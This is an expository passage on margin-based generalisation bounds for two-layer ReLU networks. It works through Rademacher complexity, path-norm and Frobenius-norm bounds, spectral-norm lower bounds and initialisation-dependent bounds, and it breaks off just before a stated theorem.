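# Margin-based generalisation bounds for two-layer ReLU networks, and what the number and norms of active neurons contribute

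## What does a margin-based generalisation bound say?

In statistical learning theory, a margin-based generalisation bound is an upper limit on the probability that a trained classifier errs on new data. It depends on how confidently the classifier gets its training data right and how complex the family of functions is from which training picked it. Theorists turned to such bounds because neural networks often have far more adjustable weights than training examples. In that case, older bounds based on the number of weights exceed 1, so they rule out no error rate.

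A network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons is about the simplest that shows the difficulty, and much of the sharpest work concerns such networks. Their complexity can depend on the sizes of their weights, the number of active neurons, or both.

### The network and its errors

A two-layer ReLU network takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and computes

f(x) = Σ_j v_j max(0, w_j·x), with j running from 1 to m.

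Each of the m hidden neurons has a vector of incoming weights w_j and an outgoing weight v_j. The function max(0, ·) is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), and a neuron is active on x when w_j·x is positive. Some versions also subtract a bias b_j inside each neuron. *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Li and colleagues, 2018) points out that an extra input coordinate that always equals 1 can replace the bias, so most formulas leave biases out. This only increases the length of the longest input from R to √(R² + 1).

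The labels y are +1 and −1, and the network predicts the sign of f(x). The training data are n examples drawn independently from an unknown distribution. The test error is the probability that the network misclassifies a fresh example from that distribution, and the training error is the fraction of the n training examples that it misclassifies.

The margin on an example is y f(x). It is positive when the prediction is correct, and large when the output is also far from zero. With several classes, the margin is the output for the correct class minus the largest other output. The margin error at γ is the share of training examples whose margin is below γ, so it counts both wrong predictions and correct ones with too small a margin.

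The ramp loss is 0 when the margin exceeds γ, 1 when the margin is below 0, and 1 − margin/γ in between. (Neyshabur and colleagues print the middle branch as margin/γ, which is a mistake because the loss would then rise as the margin grows.) On each example, the ramp loss is at least the plain error and at most the margin error, so an upper bound on its average over new data is also an upper bound on the test error. A tiny change in a margin near zero can flip the plain error from 0 to 1, but it changes the ramp loss by at most the size of that change divided by γ.

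### One classifier, and then many

Suppose someone writes down a classifier before seeing any data. Each of the n examples is then an independent trial, and Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent quantities between 0 and 1 strays from its mean, gives

|test error − training error| ≤ √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

with probability at least 1 − δ. For n = 10,000 and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) the right-hand side is √(3.69/20,000), or about 0.014. Four times as much data halves it. The size of the classifier plays no part: one with a billion weights gets the same 0.014, provided that nobody used these 10,000 examples to choose the weights.

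Training does use the sample, so the argument fails for a trained classifier. Suppose ten examples have distinct inputs and coin-flip labels, and each of 1,024 classifiers assigns labels by its own coin flips. Every classifier has a test error of 1/2. Each has a 1/1,024 chance of getting all ten examples right, and the chance that at least one does is about 63%. A procedure that picks the classifier with the lowest training error will therefore, more often than not, return one with training error 0 and test error 1/2. That gap of 1/2 exceeds the 0.43 bound that Hoeffding's inequality gives, with 95% probability, for a single classifier at n = 10. The inequality still holds for each of the 1,024 classifiers taken alone, but it doesn't cover one selected for its performance on the sample.

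The standard fix is a uniform bound, which holds for every function in a class at once and so covers whichever one training picks. For a class of N functions, the probability that the bound fails for at least one is at most N times the failure probability for a single function, and the bound on the gap becomes √((ln N + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)). This grows slowly with N, so at n = 10,000 going from one classifier to a million raises it only from 0.014 to 0.030. But a network with p weights stored as 32-bit numbers has 2^(32p) possible settings, and at n = 10,000 the bound passes 1, which makes it useless, at about 900 weights.

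The count is wasteful because it includes two networks separately even if they differ only in the last digit of one weight and give nearly the same outputs. The bound should instead depend on how much the outputs on the sample can vary across networks.

### Rademacher complexity

Rademacher complexity measures exactly that. Give each training input x_i a random sign σ_i, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and look for the function in the class F whose outputs line up best with the signs:

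R_S(F) = (1/n) · average over signs of [ the largest value over f in F of Σ_i σ_i f(x_i) ].

A small example has two data points and two functions, where f₁ outputs (1, 1) on the points and f₂ outputs (1, −1). There are four equally likely sign patterns.

| Signs | Score of f₁ | Score of f₂ | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+, +) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (+, −) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (−, +) | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| (−, −) | −2 | 0 | 0 |

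The last column averages 1, and dividing by n = 2 gives a complexity of 1/2. The function f₁ alone would score 2, 0, 0 and −2, which average 0 because a single function cannot adapt to noise. A class containing all four patterns of ±1 would score 2 every time and have complexity 1, the maximum for outputs of ±1. Multiplying all the outputs by 10 multiplies the complexity by 10, which matters below.

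### The bound

Write ℓ_γ∘F for the class of functions obtained by taking each f in F and computing its ramp loss on an example. For a class F and a margin γ that do not depend on the data, the standard result, which Neyshabur and colleagues use as their starting point, is that with probability at least 1 − δ every f in F satisfies

test error ≤ margin error at γ + 2 R_S(ℓ_γ∘F) + 3 √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

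Their version has the average ramp loss on the sample in place of the margin error, which is slightly stronger.

The 2 in the bound comes from a step called symmetrisation, and the 3 counts the square-root terms that the proof adds. The proof starts with the worst gap, over the whole class, between the average ramp loss on new data and on the sample. Replacing one training example shifts this gap by at most 1/n, so it stays within one square-root term of its mean. To bound the mean, the proof introduces a second sample of n fresh examples to stand in for new data. Swapping the i-th examples of the two samples doesn't change the distribution, so the difference between their losses can be given a random sign. Splitting the signed differences into two halves, one per sample, bounds the mean by twice the Rademacher complexity. Berner, Grohs and colleagues (2021) set out symmetrisation in *The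 Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning*. The Rademacher complexity here is an average over possible samples. Replacing it with the complexity on the actual sample adds another square-root term, which the factor of 2 doubles, making three in all. At n = 10,000 and 95% confidence, the three terms add up to 0.041.

The class ℓ_γ∘F is awkward to work with, but a contraction lemma bounds its Rademacher complexity in terms of that of F. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (Lei and Xie, 2026) states the lemma in the form needed here. Passing a class through a function with slope of magnitude at most G multiplies its Rademacher complexity by at most G. The ramp loss has slope of magnitude at most 1/γ, so the Rademacher complexity of ℓ_γ∘F is at most 1/γ times that of F.

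The idea is to treat one example at a time. Averaging over its sign pits two functions f and f′ from the class against each other, and the example contributes the difference of their losses. That is at most G times the difference of their outputs, which is what the class without the ramp would have contributed. The labels drop out as well, because a random sign times ±1 is still a random sign. So for two classes

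test error ≤ margin error at γ + (2/γ) R_S(F) + 3 √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

With c classes the step costs more; in Neyshabur and colleagues' theorem the extra factor grows like √c.

The choice of γ is a trade. Raising it shrinks the complexity term but pushes more training examples below the line. Here is how that plays out with invented figures, for a class of complexity 0.02 and n = 10,000:

| γ | Margin error | (2/γ) R_S(F) | Square-root term | Total |
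|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.041 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.041 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.041 | 0.23 |

Picking the best row after seeing the data is again selection, so the bound has to account for it. For three rows, this raises the square-root term only from 0.041 to 0.046. Koltchinskii and Panchenko's *Empirical margin distributions and bounding the generalization error of combined classifiers* proves a bound that holds for every γ between 0 and 1 at once. Its extra term is √(ln log₂(2/γ) / n), about 0.016 at n = 10,000 even for γ = 0.001, but the 2/γ in front of the complexity becomes 8/γ. The paper also shows that, for some classes, replacing the factor 1/γ with any function that grows more slowly as γ shrinks makes the inequality false.

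### Why a margin means nothing without a scale

Multiplying every outgoing weight v_j by 10 makes every output and every margin ten times larger, but changes neither the predictions nor the test error. A margin can therefore be informative about new data only relative to the size of the weights. The bound reflects this because the rescaled network has the same margin error at 10γ as the original had at γ, and its class has ten times the complexity, so the ratio R_S(F)/γ is unchanged.

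By the same reasoning, F cannot be the set of all two-layer networks. If the weights are unlimited, F contains every multiple of each of its networks, so R_S(F) is infinite. A margin bound therefore has to restrict the size of the weights, and it matters how that size is measured. Multiplying w_j by 10 and dividing v_j by 10 doesn't change f, which favours measures that this rescaling doesn't change either, such as the path norm, which is the sum over neurons of |v_j| times the length of w_j.

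### Why counting parameters does not help

The older approach measures the capacity of the class by its VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For ReLU networks of fixed depth, the VC dimension grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights P, and Berner and colleagues give a gap of order √(P ln P / n). This bound is no use once P exceeds n. Lei and Xie trained two-layer networks with more than 2·10⁸ weights to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, using 13,007 images. There P/n is above 15,000 and its square root is above 120, but the gap cannot exceed 1.

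Better constants would not make this approach work. A two-layer network with biases, unrestricted weights and at least as many neurons as training examples can take any values on n distinct inputs, so it can produce every pattern of ramp losses 0 and 1 on the sample. The complexity of ℓ_γ∘F is then 1/2, its largest possible value, and the term 2 R_S(ℓ_γ∘F) alone is 1.

Trained networks do reach this regime. Berner and colleagues recount an experiment in which convolutional ReLU networks with about 1.6 million weights fitted all 50,000 training images of the CIFAR-10 collection, and needed only slightly longer training to fit them after the experimenters replaced the labels with random ones. With the true labels, the networks also did well on new images. Any bound that depends only on the architecture and n gives the same gap in both cases. Since no classifier can beat chance on random labels,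 that gap must be too large to be useful for the true ones. A bound that depends on margins and weights could differ between the two cases.

### Where the idea came from

Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, argued that the size of the weights matters more than the size of the network. The conference version, *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, considers two-layer networks of sigmoid units (smooth, bounded activations) with unlimited width but limited weights. These networks have infinite VC dimension, but for each γ, the number of points they can label in every way with clearance γ is finite. In 2002 Koltchinskii and Panchenko replaced Bartlett's proof technique with one based on Rademacher complexity. For two layers, with the absolute weights into each neuron summing to at most A and activations of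 slope at most L, they improved the leading factor from (AL)³/γ² to (AL)²/γ.

They also had boosting in mind, a method that combines many simple rules into a weighted vote and tends to give large margins. The theory of margin bounds for boosting is now close to finished, at least for finite sets of rules. In *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets*, Larsen and Schalburg (2025) proved the first margin bound that is asymptotically tight in the trade-off between the number of rules, the margin, the share of examples that attain it, the sample size and the failure probability. A two-layer network resembles such a vote, with hidden neurons as the voters, but a ReLU neuron's weights range over a continuum, so the result does not carry over directly.

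## Which weight norms control the bound?

A margin bound has to limit the size of the weights, and for two-layer ReLU networks the simplest proof does so through the path norm,

κ = Σ_j |v_j| ‖w_j‖,

where ‖w_j‖ is the Euclidean length of neuron j's incoming weights. Write F_κ for the class of all two-layer ReLU networks, of any width, with path norm at most κ. If no input is longer than R, then

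R_S(F_κ) ≤ 2κR/√n,

and with probability at least 1 − δ every network in F_κ satisfies

test error ≤ margin error at γ + 4κR/(γ√n) + 3 √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

Neither the number of neurons m nor the input dimension d appears in the bound. With n = 10,000, R = 1, κ = 7 and γ = 1, the middle term is 0.28 for any m.

### Deriving the path-norm bound

Lei and Xie sketch the argument, which starts by fixing random signs σ_i and looking for the network f in F_κ that maximises Σ_i σ_i f(x_i).

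The ReLU is positively homogeneous, meaning that max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z) for any c ≥ 0. The length of w_j can therefore move outside the neuron:

f(x) = Σ_j v_j ‖w_j‖ max(0, u_j·x), where u_j = w_j/‖w_j‖ has length 1.

(A neuron with w_j = 0 outputs nothing and drops out.) Now define the score of a single neuron pointing in direction u as

S(u) = Σ_i σ_i max(0, u·x_i).

Then Σ_i σ_i f(x_i) = Σ_j v_j ‖w_j‖ S(u_j). The numbers v_j‖w_j‖ have absolute values that add up to at most κ, and a sum with such coefficients cannot exceed κ times the largest |S(u_j)|. Suppose that three neurons have scores 3, −5 and 2, and that κ = 7. The best choice puts a coefficient of −7 on the neuron with score −5 and nothing on the others, for a total of 35. So

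Σ_i σ_i f(x_i) ≤ κ · max over ‖u‖ ≤ 1 of |S(u)|.

This step removes the dependence on width: the left side is a sum over m neurons, while the right side involves only the best single neuron. The step is also tight, because a network with one neuron attains the maximum.

The absolute value is there because outgoing weights can be negative, and removing it introduces a factor of 2. Since S(0) = 0, the largest S(u) and the largest −S(u) are both nonnegative, so the largest |S(u)| is at most their sum. Flipping all the random signs swaps these two maxima, so they have the same average, and the average of the largest |S(u)| is at most twice that of the largest S(u). *On the Banach spaces associated with multi-layer ReLU networks* (2020) gets its factor of 2 in the same way, by taking the union of the class of single neurons and the class of their negatives.

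Next, the ReLU has slope at most 1, so by the contraction lemma, replacing max(0, u·x_i) with u·x_i cannot lower the average. The score is then linear in u, since Σ_i σ_i u·x_i = u·(Σ_i σ_i x_i). The best u of length at most 1 points along Σ_i σ_i x_i, and the score is then the length of that vector. Its squared length averages Σ_i ‖x_i‖², because the cross terms σ_i σ_k x_i·x_k average to zero. The average length is at most the square root of the average squared length, and so at most R√n. Lin and Wang's lecture notes, *Machine Learning Theory* (2021), state this bound for linear functions.

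Multiplying κ, 2 and R√n and dividing by n gives 2κR/√n. The last inequality, which replaces each ‖x_i‖ with R, is optional. Without it, the bound is (2κ/n)·√(Σ_i ‖x_i‖²), which is smaller when most inputs are much shorter than the longest.

Some versions of the contraction lemma carry an extra factor of 2 to account for absolute values around the sum. *Rethinking Breiman's Dilemma in Neural Networks* (2018) notes that Ledoux and Talagrand's version has this factor and that Meir and Zhang later dropped it. The derivation above already accounts for the absolute values, so including the factor again would needlessly give 4κR/√n.

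### How loose the constant is

No bound on the complexity of F_κ can depend on κ, R or n in a better way. Two neurons can reproduce a linear function, because

u·x = max(0, u·x) − max(0, −u·x),

and with ‖u‖ = κ/2 this pair has path norm κ. So F_κ contains every linear function whose weight vector has length at most κ/2. Khintchine's inequality, which limits how far the average length of a randomly signed sum can fall below its root mean square, then gives a complexity of at least κR/(2√2·√n) when all inputs have length R. The upper bound is larger by a factor of 4√2, or about 5.7. Lei and Xie build their own lower bound on the same pair of neurons, and so does *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks* (2025).

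The exact complexity is easy to find when the n inputs have length R and are at right angles to one another, which requires d ≥ n. The best neuron then responds equally to all the inputs with one sign and not to the others. About half the inputs have each sign, so the complexity is about κR/√(2n), or 0.71·κR/√n. The bound of 2κR/√n is nearly three times this value. The step that removes the absolute value accounts for a factor of 2, and contraction accounts for the remaining √2.

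We can also measure the incoming weights by the sum of the absolute values of w_j's entries instead of its Euclidean length. In the proof, only the treatment of the linear class changes, and R is replaced by √(2 ln(2d)) times the largest absolute value of any input coordinate. For images of 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1, that factor is about 3.8, whereas R can be as large as 28. But the path norm can grow by a factor of up to √784 = 28. This version is better when each neuron's weights are concentrated on a few pixels and worse when they are spread about equally over all of them.

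### Path norm and Frobenius norm

Many papers instead state their bounds in terms of ‖v‖·‖W‖_F, where ‖v‖ is the Euclidean norm of the vector of outgoing weights and W is the matrix whose rows are the w_j. The Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of W.

Suppose a network has two inputs and three neurons, with incoming weights (3, 4), (0, 1) and (1, 0) and outgoing weights 1, −2 and 0. It computes max(0, 3x₁ + 4x₂) − 2 max(0, x₂), and its path norm is 1·5 + 2·1 + 0·1 = 7. The Frobenius norm of the incoming weight matrix W is √(25 + 1 + 1) = √27, and the length of the outgoing weight vector v is √(1 + 4) = √5, so their product is about 11.6.

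Part of the difference comes from how each neuron divides its weight between the two layers. Multiplying w₁ by 1/√5 and v₁ by √5 gives both size √5, and multiplying w₂ by √2 and v₂ by 1/√2 gives both size √2. Neither change affects the function. The rest of the difference comes from the third neuron, which doesn't affect the output but adds 1 to the squared Frobenius norm.

| Version of the network | Path norm | ‖v‖·‖W‖_F |
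|---|---|---|
| As given | 7 | √5·√27 ≈ 11.6 |
| Layers rebalanced | 7 | √7·√8 ≈ 7.5 |
| Layers rebalanced, unused neuron dropped | 7 | √7·√7 = 7 |

All three versions compute the same function. At n = 10,000, R = 1 and γ = 1, the leading term of the margin bound is 0.28 with the path norm. With the Frobenius product, it is 0.46 for the weights as given and 0.28 for the last version.

The path norm is never the larger of the two. For any t > 0, the inequality between the geometric and arithmetic means gives |v_j| ‖w_j‖ ≤ ½(t v_j² + ‖w_j‖²/t) for each neuron. Summing over the neurons,

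κ ≤ ½ (t ‖v‖² + ‖W‖_F²/t),

and choosing t = ‖W‖_F/‖v‖ turns the right side into ‖v‖·‖W‖_F. The two are equal exactly when the ratio ‖w_j‖/|v_j| is the same for all neurons, which includes the requirement that a neuron with v_j = 0 also has w_j = 0.

The path norm can be smaller than the Frobenius product by a factor of √m. In Lei and Xie's example, every outgoing weight is 1/√m and only one neuron has nonzero incoming weights, w₁, so the path norm is ‖w₁‖/√m and the Frobenius product is ‖w₁‖.

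Because κ ≤ ‖v‖·‖W‖_F, the same derivation proves the Frobenius version of the bound, with complexity at most 2‖v‖·‖W‖_F·R/√n. *Random Feature Amplification* (2022) proves this version for a set-up common in theoretical work, where the outgoing weights stay fixed at their random initial values of ±1/√m. In that case ‖v‖ = 1, so limiting ‖W‖_F is enough to control the complexity.

### What this means for weight decay

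Weight decay adds the penalty (λ/2)(‖v‖² + ‖W‖_F²) to the training loss. Setting t = 1 in the inequality above shows that this penalty is at least λκ, with equality when every neuron is balanced, meaning that |v_j| = ‖w_j‖. A network that minimises the penalised loss must be balanced, because otherwise rescaling one of its neurons would lower the penalty without changing the loss on the data. In the example, half the sum of squares is (5 + 27)/2 = 16 for the weights as given and 7 after balancing and dropping the unused neuron.

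For a two-layer ReLU network, minimising the loss with weight decay is the same as minimising it with a path-norm penalty. *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2015) proves the equivalent statement that one can limit each neuron's incoming weight vector to length at most 1 and penalise the sum of the absolute output weights |v_j|. Weight decay therefore acts as a penalty on absolute values, although it is written as a penalty on squares.

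Weight decay therefore reduces exactly the quantity in the margin bound. At a minimum of the regularised loss, the layers are balanced, so the Frobenius and path-norm bounds agree. In a network trained without weight decay, or stopped well before the minimum, the layers need not be balanced, and the Frobenius product can be much larger than κ.

### The path norm as a norm on functions

The path norm still depends on how the function is written as a network. Two neurons with the same incoming weights w and outgoing weights +1 and −1 cancel exactly, but they add 2‖w‖ to κ. Taking the smallest path norm over all networks that compute f, including infinitely wide ones, removes this dependence and gives a norm on the function itself, called the variation norm. Liu, Dadi and Cevher (2024) explain in *Learning with Norm Constrained, Over-parameterized, Two-layer Neural Networks* that for the ReLU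 this norm coincides with the Barron norm, provided that both measure incoming weights in the same way. The functions of norm at most κ are the weighted averages of single neurons ±κ·max(0, u·x), together with their limits. The value of a linear quantity such as Σ_i σ_i f(x_i) at a weighted average never exceeds its largest value among the functions being averaged, so the derivation needs only a single neuron. Barron space, the set of functions with finite Barron norm, is much richer than the function spaces behind kernel methods, which fit a weighted sum of fixed features and need a number of examples exponential in d to approximate even one ReLU neuron.

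### From a fixed class to a trained network

The bound so far requires κ and γ to be chosen before we see the data, but we know the path norm of a trained network only after training. We can instead prove the bound for a grid of values at once, then use the grid values that fit the trained network.

One grid covers both κ and γ because rescaling a network multiplies them by the same factor, so only the ratio ρ = κR/γ matters. The leading term is 4ρ/√n. For a grid of N values, δ/N replaces δ, as it does for a class of N functions. After training, one rounds ρ up to the next grid value. This is equivalent to lowering the margin, which cannot raise the margin error, so the bound remains valid with the original margin error.

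At n = 10,000, the grid only needs to cover values of ρ from 1 to 25. The leading term reaches 1 at ρ = 25, so larger values give a vacuous bound. Values below 1 are unnecessary because |f(x)| never exceeds κR, so no example has a margin above κR. Suppose the trained network has ρ = 7, as in the example above, and δ = 0.05.

| Grid for ρ | Leading term | Square-root term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
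| None (ρ = 7 fixed in advance) | 0.28 | 0.041 | 0.32 |
| 2, 4, 8, 16 | 0.32 | 0.048 | 0.37 |
| 1, 2, 3, …, 24 | 0.28 | 0.056 | 0.34 |

The doubling grid can almost double the leading term in the worst case, and it gives no useful bound for a network with ρ between 16 and 25. The finer grid makes the square-root term slightly larger, but rounding increases the bound much less.

Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, suggest a doubling scale. Lei and Xie instead use all whole numbers and fix the margin at 1. They assign failure probability δ/(k(k + 1)) to each whole number k, so the total is δ. The resulting bound holds for every network, with κ + 1 replacing κ in the leading term and ln(2(κ + 1)(κ + 2)/δ) replacing ln(2/δ). With inputs of length 1 and κ = 7, the two terms are 0.32 and 0.060.

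### How the width dropped out, and what depth costs

Neyshabur and colleagues (2015) determined which norms in a two-parameter family give a bound with no explicit dependence on width. Each is computed by taking the ℓp norm of the weights into each neuron, then the ℓq norm of the results across neurons. For each hidden layer, their bound contains the width raised to the power max(0, 1 − 1/p − 1/q). This factor equals 1 when 1/p + 1/q ≥ 1, a condition the Frobenius norm (p = q = 2) meets with equality. Their proof has the same central step as the derivation above, in which the output neuron does best by connecting to a single neuron in the layer below.

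With three or more layers, the width matters. Replacing a neuron with many copies of itself and averaging them leaves the function unchanged but lowers the norm. With enough copies, networks of arbitrarily small norm can fit every labelling of arbitrarily many points with a margin of 1.

The paper also introduced the path regulariser, which multiplies the absolute weights along each path from an input coordinate to the output and sums these products over all paths. For two-layer networks, this is the path norm with ‖w_j‖ replaced by the ℓ1 norm of w_j.

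The 2015 bound grows exponentially with depth. Each additional layer repeats the step that removes the absolute value, so a network with L layers of weights picks up a factor of 2^(L−1). Golowich and colleagues carry out the same steps inside an exponential and take the logarithm at the end. The factors of 2 then add instead of multiplying, and 2^(L−1) becomes √(2L ln 2) + 1, which grows only like √L. *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* (Sellke, 2023) removes the √L in many cases. Its bound depends on depth only if the spectral norm is close to the Frobenius norm in nearly all the early layers.

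The newer factor does not improve the bound for two-layer networks, where it is about 2.7 and the older factor is 2. From three layers on, the newer factor is smaller (3.0 against 4 at L = 3).

### Why a limit on the spectral norm is not enough

The spectral norm of W is the most that W can stretch a vector of length 1. It is never larger than the Frobenius norm and can be smaller by a factor of up to √min(m, d). For example, a matrix with 784 perpendicular rows of length 1 has spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm 28. A bound that depended only on the spectral norm would therefore be much stronger. The analogous bound holds without the ReLU, because the network then computes the linear function v·(Wx), whose weight vector is no longer than ‖v‖ times the spectral norm of W, however many neurons there are.

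Golowich and colleagues proved that the Rademacher complexity can grow like the square root of the width when only the spectral norms of the weights are limited. This did not quite settle the question, because their construction needs networks with several outputs, and a large Rademacher complexity doesn't always mean that learning takes more examples. Large outputs raise the complexity even where the ramp loss ignores them.

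Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2022), in *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, closed this gap by counting points directly. A class shatters a set of points with clearance ε if there is some level s such that, for every way of labelling the points, a function in the class is at least s + ε on the points of one label and at most s − ε on the others. If a class can do this for many points, no learning method can guarantee an accuracy of about ε, whatever the data distribution, from far fewer examples. Take networks with ‖v‖ ≤ 1 and a hidden layer of spectral norm at most B. (Only the product of the two limits matters, since weight can move between the layers.) If d is large enough and ε small enough, networks of width m can shatter a number of points proportional to

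B²R²m/ε².

So the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the width.

The proof is short enough to follow. Take n inputs of length R at right angles to one another and label each 0 or 1 in any way at all. The network should output 0 on the inputs labelled 0 and at least 2ε on those labelled 1. Give every neuron the outgoing weight 1/√m, and draw a random sign s_ji for each neuron j and input i. The incoming weights are

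w_j = (a/R²) · Σ s_ji x_i, summed over the inputs with label 1,

where a is a number to be fixed later. Because the inputs are at right angles, w_j·x_i equals a·s_ji if input i has label 1, and 0 if it has label 0. On an input with label 0, every neuron outputs 0. On an input with label 1, about half the neurons have the sign +1 and output a, while the rest output 0, so the network's output is about (1/√m)·(m/2)·a = a√m/2.

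A random m × n matrix of signs has a spectral norm of at most a constant times √m + √n, so for n ≥ m the spectral norm of W is about a√n/R, up to a constant. If the spectral norm is limited to B, a can be about BR/√n, and the output on the inputs labelled 1 is then about ½BR·√(m/n). This stays above 2ε until n reaches the order of B²R²m/ε². While m ≤ n, adding neurons increases the output without changing the order of the spectral norm.

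The construction works because the ReLU prevents cancellation. With an identity activation, the neurons with signs +1 and −1 would cancel on each input, leaving an output near 0. The ReLU sets the negative half to zero, and the positive half adds up. Vardi and colleagues illustrate this with absolute values in place of the ReLU. A 4 × 4 matrix with entries ±½ and orthogonal rows has spectral norm 1, but taking absolute values makes every entry ½ and raises the norm to 2. For an m × m matrix of the same kind with entries ±1/√m, the norm rises from 1 to √m.

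A limit on the Frobenius norm rules this out, because every neuron adds to that norm. The matrix in the construction has mn random entries, so its Frobenius norm can be as large as a√(mn)/R, which is √m times its spectral norm. If the Frobenius norm is limited to B, a can be at most BR/√(mn) when all the labels are 1. The output is then ½BR/√n, which does not depend on m. The general upper bound follows from κ ≤ ‖v‖·‖W‖_F and the single-neuron step.

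The same inequality also gives a bound under a spectral-norm limit. The Frobenius norm is at most √min(m, d) times the spectral norm, so the complexity is at most 2BR·√min(m, d)/√n when ‖v‖ ≤ 1. This bound stops growing with the width m once m reaches the input dimension d, which is why the lower bound needs high-dimensional inputs.

Vardi and colleagues also extended the Frobenius result beyond the ReLU, to any activation that is zero at zero and has slope at most L. Such an activation need not be homogeneous, so moving the length of w_j outside the neuron can change the activation's shape. Their proof therefore covers all activations that meet these two conditions at once. With ‖v‖ ≤ 1 and ‖W‖_F ≤ B, the complexity falls below ε once n is a constant times (LBR/ε)²(1 + ln³ n). The ln³ n term comes from the larger class, and the path-norm derivation avoids it for the ReLU.

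### Where a spectral limit does suffice

The lower bound depends on the ReLU's kink at zero. For smooth enough activations, limiting the spectral norm of the weights gives a bound that does not depend on width. Vardi and colleagues prove this for activations with a power series Σ_j a_j z^j whose coefficients shrink fast enough, with BR replaced by Σ_j |a_j|(BR)^j. One of their examples is a smoothed ReLU whose bend sharpens as a parameter r increases. Its bound grows like exp((rBR)²), so it becomes useless as the function approaches the real ReLU.

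Convolutional layers are another exception. Every neuron applies the same filter to a different patch of the input, so the spectral norm of W is at least the Euclidean norm of the filter. Bounding the spectral norm therefore leaves W far less freedom than a general matrix has. With ‖v‖ ≤ 1, activations of slope at most 1 and a linear output layer, the complexity is at most ε once n ≥ 2·O·(BR/ε)². O is the largest number of patches that contain any one input coordinate, so it is 1 when patches do not overlap.

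It is less clear whether a small input dimension d helps under a Frobenius limit. The width-free upper bound on the number of examples is of order (BR/ε)² for every d. For fixed d, Vardi and colleagues constructed only about min(md, (BR/ε)·√d) shattered points, up to logarithmic factors, and only when that number is larger than a constant times d. For wide networks with d much smaller than (BR/ε)², this number is well below the upper bound. They left open which of the two bounds is closer to the truth.

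## Is it better to measure weights from their starting values?

The norms so far measure the weights from zero. But training starts from random weights, which can make up most of the norm in a wide network. Kaiming initialisation, a common default, usually draws the entries of each w_j with variance 2/d and each v_j with variance 2/m. Then w_j has length about √2 and |v_j| averages about 1.1/√m, so the path norm is about 1.6√m before training. For d = 1,024, m = 262,144, n = 10,000 and R = γ = 1, this makes the leading term 4κR/(γ√n) of the path-norm bound about 33.

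The starting weights are drawn at random without using the data, so they do not depend on the sample. A proof can therefore treat the starting matrix W⁰, with rows w_j⁰, as fixed and bound only how far the weights move from it. This helps if the weights move a small distance compared with their norms.

### How far the weights move

In a 2018 paper, Neyshabur and colleagues measured how far weights move from their starting values during training. They trained two-layer ReLU networks on CIFAR-10, repeatedly doubling the width from 8 to 32,768 neurons, without weight decay, dropout or batch normalisation. A width of 128 was enough to fit every training image, but the test error kept falling well beyond that width.

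As the width grew, the Frobenius norm of W first fell and then rose, while the distance ‖W − W⁰‖_F fell, so the rise in the norm came from the random starting weights. In narrow networks a neuron's trained weights were almost at right angles to its starting weights, and in wide ones they pointed in almost the same direction. The output layer's norm and its distance from its starting weights both fell with width and stayed close to each other, so measuring that layer from its starting weights has little benefit.

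The paper defines a neuron's unit capacity as β_j = ‖w_j − w_j⁰‖, the distance its incoming weights have moved from their starting values, and its unit impact as α_j = ‖v_j‖, the length of its vector of outgoing weights (one weight per class, so α_j = |v_j| for a single output). Both quantities shrank faster than 1/√m as the number of neurons m grew, so the sum Σ_j α_jβ_j fell. The sum would have stayed constant if both had shrunk exactly like 1/√m.

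### A bound built neuron by neuron

Choose limits α_j and β_j for every neuron before seeing the data, and let F be the class of networks that respect them. Write a_j for the root mean square of w_j⁰·x_i over the training inputs, which is the typical size of neuron j's input at the start. Theorem 1 of Neyshabur and colleagues implies, for c classes,

R_S(ℓ_γ∘F) ≤ (2√(2c) + 2)/(γ√n) · Σ_j α_j (β_j R + a_j).

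Earlier proofs had treated each layer as a whole, using the most that it can stretch a vector. Here the complexity splits into one piece per neuron. For a single output the argument is short. Each neuron has its own limits, so the largest value of

Σ_i σ_i f(x_i) = Σ_j v_j Σ_i σ_i max(0, w_j·x_i)

is the sum of the largest values for the separate neurons. For each neuron, write its output as the starting output max(0, w_j⁰·x) plus the change since the start. The starting output is a fixed function, so only v_j can adapt to the signs, and its contribution averages at most α_j a_j √n. The change is zero when w_j = w_j⁰, so removing the absolute value costs a factor of 2, as in the path-norm proof. Contraction then replaces the ReLU with w_j·x. Since Σ_i σ_i w_j⁰·x_i averages to zero, only w_j − w_j⁰ matters, and the contribution is at most 2α_jβ_jR√n. Adding up and dividing by n gives

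R_S(F) ≤ (1/√n) · Σ_j α_j (2β_j R + a_j).

If W⁰ = 0, the a_j are zero and the theorem reduces to the earlier path-norm bound, because every network in F has path norm at most Σ_j α_jβ_j. So the theorem is useful only because it allows nonzero starting weights.

The paper also proves that the sum Σ_j α_jβ_j cannot be removed from the bound. For W⁰ = 0 and d = m ≤ n, there are inputs for which the complexity of F is at least a constant times Σ_j α_jβ_j · R/√n. The inputs fall into m equal groups, one along each coordinate axis, and the weights come from a matrix of ± entries with orthogonal rows. This lower bound holds even if the spectral norm of W is limited to at most the largest β_j. When all α_j are equal and all β_j are equal, it gives the same √m growth under a spectral-norm limit as Golowich and colleagues' construction, but with only one output.

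### The cost of guessing 2m numbers

Theorem 1 needs the α_j and β_j in advance, but we know them only after training. For the path norm, a grid over the single ratio κR/γ solved this problem. Here the grid has to cover 2m numbers, and its size grows exponentially with m. The logarithm of its size, which is what enters the bound, grows in proportion to m. The resulting Theorem 2 holds for every network with probability at least 1 − δ:

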